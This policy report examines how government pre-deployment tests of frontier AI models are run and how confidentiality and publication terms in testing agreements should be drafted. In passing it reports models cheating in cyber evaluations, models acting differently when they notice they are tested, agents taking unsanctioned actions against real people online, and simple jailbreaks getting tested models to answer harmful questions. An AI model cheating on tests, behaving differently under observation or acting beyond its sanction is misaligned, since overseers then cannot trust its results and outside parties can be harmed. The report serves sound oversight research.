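# Publishing the results of government AI tests under confidentiality agreements

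## What governments test, and why part of the results stays secret

Governments test advanced AI models to learn what the models can do and how well their protections work. Many of these tests are pre-deployment evaluations, which take place before a model's public release. In the United States and the United Kingdom, developers voluntarily sign testing agreements, which are contracts or memoranda that give a government body access to their models. The testers look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Some of the findings appear in published reports, but much of the rest stays with the government and the developer, for reasons that vary widely with the type of finding.

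### Who does the testing

In November 2023, the UK government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into a testing body called the AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government said the institute would not be a regulator. Its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests, and it would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for a company's decision to release one. The institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025.

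The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, set up after a 2023 executive order by President Biden within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement at the time, quoted in the engineering society ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing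 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses the new name. The centre signed its May 2026 agreements as CAISI, which is still the more familiar name.

The US centre is small. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and had no permanent leader in November 2026. As of May 2026, Congress had not made the centre permanent by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

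The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, draws its authority from the AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it, and fine a company that refuses. American and British testers, by contrast, may lose access if they lose a developer's goodwill. This difference explains most of the secrecy described below.

### From access to report

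*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes UK AISI's procedure as it stood after roughly a year of work. Before anyone works with the model, staff design the experiments and draft the report, and colleagues review and approve both. The draft covers the method, the baselines (how humans or earlier models do on the same tasks), the scoring, and the headline statements the team expects to make. The institute does this early because time is short once a release date is near. The report is therefore also drafted before anyone knows whether the results will embarrass the developer.

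The developer then provides access. UK AISI asks for the version of the model that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch the safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples UK AISI chooses. The developer's engineers talk to the testers before and during the test. They also share results from the company's internal evaluations, which the testers use to calibrate their own.

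Testing has up to three tiers. In the lightest, which is automated, the model answers sets of questions or works through longer tasks with software tools, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a target computer system. These tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two devising new attacks by hand and trying harder to draw out what the model can do. The heaviest tier is for large jumps in ability and can last several weeks. Domain experts probe the model at length, a practice known as red teaming, and the institute may run studies comparing people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who use existing tools such as internet search. UK AISI called this scheme its ideal end state, so any particular test may have been less thorough.

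Human experts score the answers, or a second AI model scores them using a marking guide that experts wrote. The institute then reports the results to the developer first, before the model's release if the schedule allows, and the developer may strengthen its safeguards in response. Any public report normally comes later.

### What a test leaves behind

After a test, the government holds several kinds of information, and the question of whether to make it public should be considered separately for each kind.

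Scores are the easiest results to publish. A percentage on a set of cyber tasks gives an attacker nothing to use. Before a model's release, however, competitors could use that percentage to judge how strong the model is. A score can also mislead when published without explanation, and UK AISI warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. The decisions about scores are therefore mostly about when to publish them and how much explanation to include.

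Transcripts, which record what the testers typed and what the model answered, are harder to publish. In a test of weapons knowledge, the correct answers are hazardous detail, meaning information that could help someone cause harm, whether or not a government has classified it. But an outside scientist would want the transcripts most, because nobody can check the grading without them.

Successful attacks on a model's safeguards, often called jailbreaks, get the model to comply with requests it should refuse. The developer needs to know the exact attack to fix the weakness. If the testing body publishes the attack before the fix, other people can use it too. Publishing it afterward is less dangerous, though the same attack may still work on another company's model.

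The developer gives government testers advice on how to draw out the model's abilities, details of the safeguards it plans, and the results of its internal tests. Much of this is proprietary information, meaning trade secrets and other commercial material shared in confidence. UK AISI protects it by giving each main company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name, and by limiting access to named lists of staff who need to know.

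Governments keep their test questions secret from others, including the developers. If the questions end up in training data, a later model may score well from memory. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that companies do not log its tests, and wants to share enough for a company to trust the findings "without revealing our full testing methodology". Some test material is published. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the American centre.

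Testers also give the developer advice. If this advice were published, readers could compare it with the released model and see whether the company had acted on it. That is a good reason to publish it, but also a reason for a company to oppose publication. Governments can also withhold findings from developers. UK AISI wrote that it was still working out how to disclose findings that touch on national security to a developer, so a company may not automatically learn everything a government found in its model.

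### The agreements, 2024 to 2026

The American agreements began on 29 August 2024 with memoranda of understanding between the US AI Safety Institute and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda provided that the institute would receive major new models before and after public release, and that the parties would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. NIST said in its announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, that the institute also planned to work closely with its British partner to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

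On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements cover testing before and after release as well as research, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put the centre's completed evaluations at more than 40, some of them on models still unreleased. NIST also stated that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, a policy document of July 2025. It did not name the earlier partners. Tom's Hardware identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, which meant that every major American developer at the frontier had now agreed to voluntary testing. (The Commerce Department took the announcement off its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted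 from US government website*.)

The institute's 2024 announcement focused mostly on safety research, while CAISI's 2026 announcement focused on national security and the state of international AI competition. Both include promises of information for the government and feedback for the companies, but neither includes a commitment to publish test results. The agreements themselves may still have publication terms, since a press release is a summary.

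Britain's arrangement began in a similar way. The institute's 2023 founding paper said that leading AI companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access. The government would seek the same access for the institute, so that its researchers could run evaluations and "share the results, as appropriate". The later argument over publication is almost entirely about who decides what "as appropriate" covers.

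### Weakened safeguards and classified settings

In the May 2026 announcement, NIST disclosed that developers frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked on that occasion, not whether the model could have given a correct answer. Anyone who gets around the safeguard can use whatever abilities the model has, so testers need to measure those abilities directly. They can also compare the model with and without its full safeguards to judge how much protection the safeguards add.

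Testing models without safeguards makes the results harder to publish. The scores describe a system that the public will never use, and a careless headline could attribute them to the released product. The transcripts will also contain more hazardous detail because the model wasn't refusing requests. The model itself must be kept secure too. UK AISI acknowledged that evaluators' own work might produce systems riskier than the ones they started with.

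Some testing is classified because judging whether a model's answer about a weapon would work can require knowledge that the state keeps secret. In that case, the marking guide is classified before the test begins. The UK government justified having a public testing body by arguing that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because only they have access to such sensitive knowledge. The American agreements of 2026 allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes from national security experts at several agencies. NIST now describes CAISI's mandate as leading "unclassified evaluations" and coordinating with bodies such as the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. One model may therefore go through both an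 unclassified test that could in principle lead to a public report and classified work whose results CAISI could not release on its own authority.

### What secrecy buys, and what it costs

Developers will share more with a government that keeps their secrets. A company that expects its unreleased model's weaknesses to appear in the press, or its methods to reach a rival, can send a weaker version, delay sending it, or stop sending models. The founding paper for the British institute expressed the hope that it might be a trusted intermediary, since competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms can tell one another directly. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 rests on the same reasoning. It provides for developers to give the government voluntary access to certain models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump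 signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). That access is "subject to appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", along with nondisclosure requirements, according to the wording quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026).

This argument from incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show how much secrecy the access requires. A developer has its own reasons to want a government test, because it may learn about a flaw before its customers do and can tell them that someone independent has checked its system. It would probably accept some publication in return.

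The public can rely only on the results it can see. In 2023 the British government complained that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where outsiders could not verify the results. A government test with private findings helps officials, but everyone else must then trust the government as well as the company. ABC News compared AI testing with car safety testing, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the data and share it with the public. The comparison is only partly fair, because nobody can use a crash-test report to make other people's cars more dangerous, whereas a working jailbreak or a good answer about a pathogen is itself dangerous in the way the testers were trying to measure. That danger is a much stronger reason to withhold the jailbreak and the answer than to withhold the score.

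### Secret results and secret rules

The discussion so far has mostly been about secret results, meaning what a particular test found in a particular model. Governments can also keep the rules secret: the terms of the agreement, the tests in use, the level at which a result counts as alarming, and who decides.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials, including the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. That process is also meant to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials, according to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a summary on the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. If the government then announced that a new model fell below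 the threshold, the result would be public, but outsiders still couldn't tell what the model failed to do or how far below the threshold it was.

UK AISI keeps many of its findings private, but it has published its tiers of testing and its scoring methods, so readers can judge whether the method is sound. It runs its tests on Inspect, a software framework it built and released for anyone to use. Some secrecy about rules is unavoidable, as with exam questions, and publishing a precise threshold might help a developer or an adversary stay just below it. But the commercial case for confidentiality, though strong for the details of an unreleased model, hardly applies to a government's own criteria for calling a model dangerous.

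## Writing the confidentiality and publication terms

The parties to a testing agreement have to decide who may publish what before anyone knows what the test will find. Outsiders know little about how they have done this, because neither the American nor the British testing body appears to have published a testing agreement. NIST described the 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in a press release but did not attach them. NIST disclosed little about how the 2026 agreements were drafted, except that they leave flexibility to respond to further advances in AI.

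Government documents about the wider American testing framework have also been hard to get. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued and obtained 132 pages of records, which he thought revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

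### What the British memoranda contain

Britain has published three memoranda with developers, all signed by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent department. They mostly cover public services, infrastructure and scientific research, with a short passage on security.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the two sides to continue an existing research collaboration through Anthropic's partnership with UK AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has looser wording, under which the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) contains the most definite promise, that the company will give UK AISI priority technical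 access to its frontier models. That memorandum runs for 36 months.

None of the three memoranda has a term on keeping test results confidential or publishing them. All three are voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which leaves room for separate contracts. The terms that govern UK AISI's tests are therefore probably in documents the government has not released. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had agreed measurable deliverables with the three companies. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the "full details of these agreements" were on the government's website, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is true of the memoranda, but they don't cover what happens to test results.

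### A memorandum or a CRADA

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the American memoranda of 2024 as not legally binding, like the British ones. If one side breaks a non-binding memorandum, the other cannot sue to enforce it and can only cooperate less. A developer can also stop sending models. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic reportedly gave UK AISI no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before launch in September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The parties can add a binding confidentiality contract to a memorandum, and a careful developer would ask for one before sharing anything sensitive.

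A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a US legal form governed by section 3710a of Title 15 of the US Code. Under the definition in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the official text, a federal laboratory contributes staff, services, facilities, equipment or other resources to a specified research effort, but no money. The outside party contributes the same kinds of resources and may also contribute money. The definition covers "any agreement" that fits this description, so a document's title doesn't determine whether it is a CRADA, though a non-binding memorandum may not qualify. NIST has not disclosed whether its 2026 agreements are CRADAs.

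The choice of form matters because a CRADA brings statutory protection for secrets, under subsection (c)(7). The first half of the subsection bars the government from disclosing trade secrets, or confidential commercial or financial information, that it obtains from its partner company through the joint work. This flat prohibition has no time limit.

The second half covers information that the joint work produces. Suppose NIST tests an unreleased model and finds that it completes 40% of a set of cyber tasks. Although NIST measured that figure itself, the laboratory's director may protect it from dissemination if it would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had the company supplied it. A figure about an unreleased model quite possibly meets that condition. The protection can last up to five years after the figure's creation and can include exempting it from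 freedom of information requests. The agency can extend the period to 30 years if the information, such as nuclear technology, might reasonably need that long to reach the market.

Because the law says "may", NIST can choose whether to withhold the results, although it must not release the company's own secrets. A developer negotiating a CRADA will want the director to promise the full five years in advance. If the government wants to publish, it should refuse, or limit the promise to named kinds of result. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 to move technology from federal laboratories into industry, where an invention can take years to become a product. Developers replace their AI models far faster, so a score from April 2026 that stayed secret until April 2031 would describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

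### What counts as proprietary

The closest public text to an American testing agreement is NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), a template for joint research on any subject between NIST and one company. The actual agreements with AI developers may differ from it a great deal, but it has a clause for nearly every issue that a testing agreement must cover.

(NIST also has a separate CRADA for its AI Consortium, a research group that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. That document is a worse guide to testing. Members may describe their role only in a fixed text, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.)

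Under the 2018 template, proprietary information is confidential scientific, business or financial information that the company provides to NIST and developed entirely at private expense. It also includes data that the company creates alone, at its own facilities, during the project. There are six exceptions. Information isn't proprietary if:

- NIST already had it;
- it is public, or becomes public through no fault of NIST;
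- NIST received it from someone else who owed no duty of confidence;
- the company gave it to someone else without imposing such a duty;
- NIST released it with the company's prior written approval;
- NIST developed it independently, without reference to what the company disclosed.

In an AI test, this definition clearly covers a description of planned safeguards. It also covers the developer's internal test results until the developer publishes them in its system card (the report that usually accompanies a release). Results the government produces are harder to classify. The developer did not provide the score or the successful jailbreak, so on a literal reading neither is proprietary. But a jailbreak may reveal how a safeguard works, and a score may reveal that an unreleased model exists. The developer's claim to control the result also grows stronger the more it helps with the test. For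 example, NIST could not easily rely on the exception for independent work if its testers had used the developer's advice on drawing out the model's abilities.

Private evaluators have already faced this problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. A testing agreement can prevent some of these arguments by listing what will not count as proprietary once the model is public. The list could sensibly include the headline scores, the version tested, the access the testers had, and the testing body's own conclusions about risk.

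The company must mark all proprietary information it delivers with a notice, and must deliver no more than the research plan requires. This works for documents, but much of what a developer tells AI testers comes up in calls and chat messages between engineers, and a phone call can't be marked. The definition of proprietary information doesn't mention marking, so the company could still claim protection for something it forgot to mark. A testing agreement could require the developer to confirm spoken disclosures in writing within, say, ten days, and treat any it doesn't confirm as unprotected.

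### Who owns the results and who may see them

In the template, "CRADA Data" means all recorded information that either side first produces during the work, including software. For an AI test, this would include scores, transcripts and grading notes. Data that NIST employees prepare, alone or jointly with the company, has no US copyright because it is government work. Each side may use all of the data for its own purposes, subject to its other obligations, so ownership matters less than the limits on use and disclosure.

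The same article requires the two sides to exchange all CRADA Data, which would be a mistake in a testing agreement. The definition would cover any test questions that government staff wrote for this particular model, though not those the government wrote before signing. The developer could demand the covered questions, and they might then end up in training data. The agreement should exempt test questions and marking guides from the exchange, along with any finding that national security rules prevent the government from sharing.

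NIST may use proprietary information only for the purposes in the research plan. Unless the law requires disclosure, it needs the company's written consent to share the information with any other person or organisation. Taken literally, this restriction covers sharing with the British institute and probably with other American agencies. Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, so a testing agreement has to name their agencies in advance or include the company's standing consent. The template also preserves the rights of federal employees to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing to an inspector general.

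The terms should also mention contractors. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, which covers another evaluation programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), tells the companies supplying applications that NIST intends to hire contractors to run the test interface. The contractors receive initial results and the evaluation logs and remove personal details from them. A company that reads this before signing can object to a contractor that also works for a competitor.

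### Three ways to control publication

The parties can give the developer a veto, give it a fixed time to comment, or leave the decision to the government.

The clearest examples of a veto are in private contracts. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its report without the AI company's consent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has been unusually open about such terms. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was a check for confidential material and intellectual property, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. METR could publish anything based only on public information,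 but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The arrangement was not new. METR had put the same notice on its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's report on GPT-5, from August 2025, also had a "Note on independence", and when a reader asked about the redactions, Lucas Sato of METR listed them:

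- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist";
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato added that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. By his account, OpenAI used a broad power narrowly, but it may not always do so. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on an incident involving AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers maintained that the main conclusions had survived.

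The argument for a veto is that developers will give evaluators more access if they can block publication. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without its usual safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and information about internal incidents. METR considers it valuable that developers can share technical details in confidence. But a veto gives readers less reason to trust what is published, and it lets a developer block a report simply by not answering.

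The NIST template allows comment within a deadline. Before either side publishes, the other has 30 days to check that the draft doesn't accidentally disclose proprietary information or an invention that still needs a patent. The clause gives no right to approve the text or object to its conclusions. If the developer doesn't respond within 30 days, NIST may publish, whereas under METR's terms silence would have stopped the report. The deadline gives both sides a date to plan around and pushes the developer to identify the particular sentence that would do harm. NIST still can't release proprietary information without the developer's consent, so the developer keeps a limited veto, and how much it can block depends on how broadly the agreement defines "proprietary".

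AI companies have recently moved toward something like this, at least in public. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts, and said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Any testing agreement should allow that disclosure, since it barely burdens the developer and lets readers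 know that something is missing.

Under government discretion, officials decide what to publish. They can weigh national security concerns that a company can't see, and they can publish over its objection if the public needs a warning. They can also withhold everything, including whether a test took place. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. In the United States, CAISSI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Discretion can therefore leave as much unpublished as a veto, and outsiders may not learn who decided to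 withhold it.

A deadline for comments seems the best of the three options for scores, methods and conclusions. A general veto adds little legitimate protection for these, because the rule on proprietary information already covers the developer's secrets. A veto makes more sense for a short list of material that the developer supplied, such as safeguard designs and raw reasoning. The government needs discretion over hazardous detail and classified information, but the agreement could still require it to announce briefly, by a fixed date, that it had withheld something.

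### How long review lasts

A deadline is useful only if it fits the pace of AI releases. Suppose a developer gives access 30 days before launch, the earliest point under the executive order of June 2026, and testing takes 20 days. The testers finish their draft on the last day of testing and send it for a 30-day review.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 days before launch | Testing begins |
| 10 days before launch | Testing ends and review begins |
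| Launch day | The public can use the model |
| 20 days after launch | Earliest publication |
| 50 days after launch | Earliest publication with one 30-day extension |

People would use the model for almost three weeks before they could read the government's findings, or for seven weeks with the extension. (The NIST template doesn't provide for an extension, but the parties could add one.) To publish on launch day after a 30-day review, the testers would have to finish 30 days before launch, but in this example they only get access that day. A 10-day review would let them publish on launch day.

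Ten days should be enough for a developer to review most reports. Thirty days is reasonable in ordinary research, where a company may need to file a patent application before publication. An evaluation report seldom contains a patentable invention, so the developer mainly has to look for its own secrets. UK AISI drafts the method and scoring sections before testing starts, and a developer could review those while the tests run, leaving only the results for the last ten days. An extension should apply only to passages the developer has identified, so that the rest of the report can appear on time. Launch also leaves the developer with less to check, because whatever it announces that day is no longer proprietary.

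### Disputes and emergencies

Under the template, a dispute that the parties can't settle goes to the people who signed the agreement. If they can't agree either, there is no arbitrator, and either side may terminate at once. Each side may also terminate for any reason on 30 days' notice. This may be enough in ordinary research, where both sides want the project to continue, but in AI testing it gives the developer leverage, because a government that insists on publishing one report may lose access to the next model.

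The parties could instead name a neutral expert, with the right security clearance, to decide within a few days whether a disputed passage contains proprietary information. The expert would rule only on that question, not on whether the conclusion was fair. The agreement should also state that the right to publish completed results survives termination. Otherwise a developer could try to stop an unwelcome report by ending the agreement during the review.

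The template has no clause that lets a tester act faster after a dangerous discovery. Its force majeure clause only excuses a party that can't perform its obligations because of floods, wars, strikes or similar events. If a model found a serious flaw in software that hospitals use, NIST could probably warn the software's maker privately at once, because the 30-day review applies to public disclosure. But NIST would need the developer's written consent if the warning revealed proprietary information about the model.

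A testing agreement should therefore have its own emergency clause. The clause would name the officials who can invoke it and whom they may warn, such as other agencies or the maker of the vulnerable software. It would cut the developer's review from weeks to hours and limit the warning to what the recipient needs in order to respond. The developer would have less reason to fear the clause if it permitted only private warnings at first and left the public report on the normal timetable.

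## Sorting findings into publishable, confidential and classified

Someone has to apply the testing agreement's publication rules to each result. One sentence in a draft report may contain a score that is safe to publish, the name of a pathogen that should be withheld, and a safeguard that the developer described in confidence. Testers should therefore split the draft into the smallest findings that make sense on their own and sort those, because one sensitive detail can otherwise keep a whole page secret.

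### Five questions for each finding

| Question | Who can answer it | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Is the finding classified, or does it draw on classified material? | An official with authority over that material | On a date the official sets, or when the agency declassifies the material |
| Does it contain hazardous detail? | Specialists in the field who did not run the test | Once a year, and whenever the same information appears elsewhere |
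| Does it describe a weakness that nobody has fixed? | Whoever can fix it, with the testers checking the fix | When the fix is ready, or at a deadline |
| Does it expose test questions that must stay unseen? | The team that maintains the test | When the team retires the test |
| Does it reveal proprietary information? | The testing body, after hearing the developer | On launch day |

Classification comes first because it limits who can help with the other questions. Testers can't ask a developer to check a classified finding for trade secrets unless the developer has staff with the right clearance. A finding that looks harmless can also draw on classified material. If testers use a classified marking guide to grade an answer about a weapon, reporting that the model answered correctly reveals what is in the guide to anyone who sees the answer. UK AISI can consult specialists on such cases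 because it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

When reviewing hazardous detail, the specialists should ask what the text would let a reader do that a textbook and a search engine wouldn't. The people who ran the test are poor judges of this because, after weeks with the material, little of it still surprises them.

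A weakness may need fixing in more than one system. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that a flaw report give the system, the time, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and how often the bad output appears, partly to help identify flaws that transfer to other systems. If a jailbreak also works on a rival's model, the finding still describes an unfixed weakness after the first developer has fixed its own model. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may never be a fix, because the developer can't patch copies it no longer controls. The testers then need another basis for deciding whether to publish, such as how much harm the method would add to what attackers already know.

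The developer can explain what it regards as secret, but the testing body should decide for itself what meets the agreement's definition, and check again on launch day.

Developers have proposed a similar scheme for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which the industry group issued in March 2025, has three levels of disclosure:

- The public would normally learn the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations.
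- Trusted agencies, researchers and other developers would also see the detailed methods and the full account of how someone might cause harm.
- Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets would go only to those who need them to make decisions.

The Forum would let the level of detail depend on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, evaluators might publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness when evaluators claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check that claim. Both ideas are sensible for a single report, but over several reports readers would learn that a short report means a bad result, and the omission would reveal what it was meant to hide. A testing body can avoid this by deciding before the test which items every report will contain.

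### Can a developer game a published method?

UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says that the institute keeps details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". The institute aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security-related information. The document doesn't explain who selects the portion or whether readers will know what is missing. The word "sensitive" is also vague, and could cover embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones.

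The worry about manipulation is well founded for test questions. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned in May 2024 that developers can game tests by training on the evaluation data or by choosing strategically which evaluations to use. Secret questions also let testers check whether a model has been trained on the public ones. UK AISI wrote ten private cyber challenges for a round of tests in April 2024. The models did about as well on them as on the public challenges, so UK AISI concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the public scores.

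The argument is much weaker for the rest of the method. A developer gains almost nothing from learning how many questions there were, how many attempts the model had, or how the testers calculated the average. Readers need all three to interpret a score.

Descriptions of the test environment are harder to sort, because a model might use them even if its developer doesn't. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In an earlier review of more than 2,700 transcripts, it found a few cases where models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. If a detailed plan of a simulated network gets into training data, a later model might recognise the network. That is a good reason to keep the plan secret, but only until the testers replace the network.

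Secrecy about methods makes results hard to check. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society and proposed a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. They argue that reporting too little detail makes claims less credible and harder to replicate. In one example, OpenAI changed a public biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers need to know about the change to compare the new scores with the old ones.

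Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. UK AISI raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by improving its scaffold. A reader who doesn't know which scaffold the testers used can't tell whether a ten-point gap between two models comes from the models or the setup. Outside reviewers might also catch mistakes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) says pre-deployment tests are sometimes done under severe time pressure, and argues that more detailed reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. Outsiders without the private questions or the same version of the model can't reproduce many of UK AISI's evaluations, though UK AISI calls them "reproducible".

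McCaslin and colleagues suggest a compromise for details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer shows these details to an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. When the institute is the publisher, it can't fill this role, but a partner institute abroad or a cleared academic panel could.

UK AISI has been more open about its methods than its 2024 policy suggests. Besides Inspect, it has released a benchmark for self-replication and, in June 2026, parts of its evaluation software. The policy would be easier to defend if it covered only questions, marking guides and environments still in use.

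### Releasing part of a finding

When a finding fails one of the five questions, the testers can often still publish some of it.

**Redaction** removes the dangerous or secret words and leaves the rest. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that a report on a biology benchmark include one example question, with a detail such as the name of the virus removed. Redaction does the least damage when readers can see how much is missing, so a black bar or a note such as "two of eight attack types omitted" is better than a smoothly rewritten paragraph that hides the gap.

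Testers can also give **a range in place of an exact score**. This hides how close a model came to a secret threshold, or how well it did on a small set of dangerous questions. But if the published bands are 50–75% and 75–100%, a model could improve from 52% to 74% and stay in the same band, while a rise from 74% to 76% would look like a large improvement. The testers should fix the bands before they see the results, so that nobody can choose them to make a model look better.

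**Pooling** combines the results of several models or tests. It is useful for showing a trend but of little use to anyone who wants to know about a particular product.

**Anonymous names** let a report give separate results for each model without identifying it. If each model keeps the same pseudonym throughout, readers can still see whether the model that is strongest in biology also has the weakest safeguards.

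**Delay** suits unfixed weaknesses best, because the reason for secrecy ends once the weakness is fixed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that outside researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. The Frontier Model Forum would allow wider sharing after a fix or after a preset time, such as 12 months. Without the preset time, a developer could keep a finding secret by never fixing the problem.

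In 2026, UK AISI briefly delayed publishing its findings after AI agents it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations online. It first told GitHub, the software platform where much of this happened, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) then gave the number of test runs, the number of harmful actions and the names of the models responsible.

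### Five models named after colours

UK AISI published its first technical report on its tests, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, on 20 May 2024. The report covered five models that were already publicly available. The institute called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

Readers could learn a good deal about the models as a group. Most did about as well as human experts on more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology. The best solved over half of a set of cyber challenges for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and none completed the longer tasks. With simple jailbreaks, every model in the safeguards chart answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

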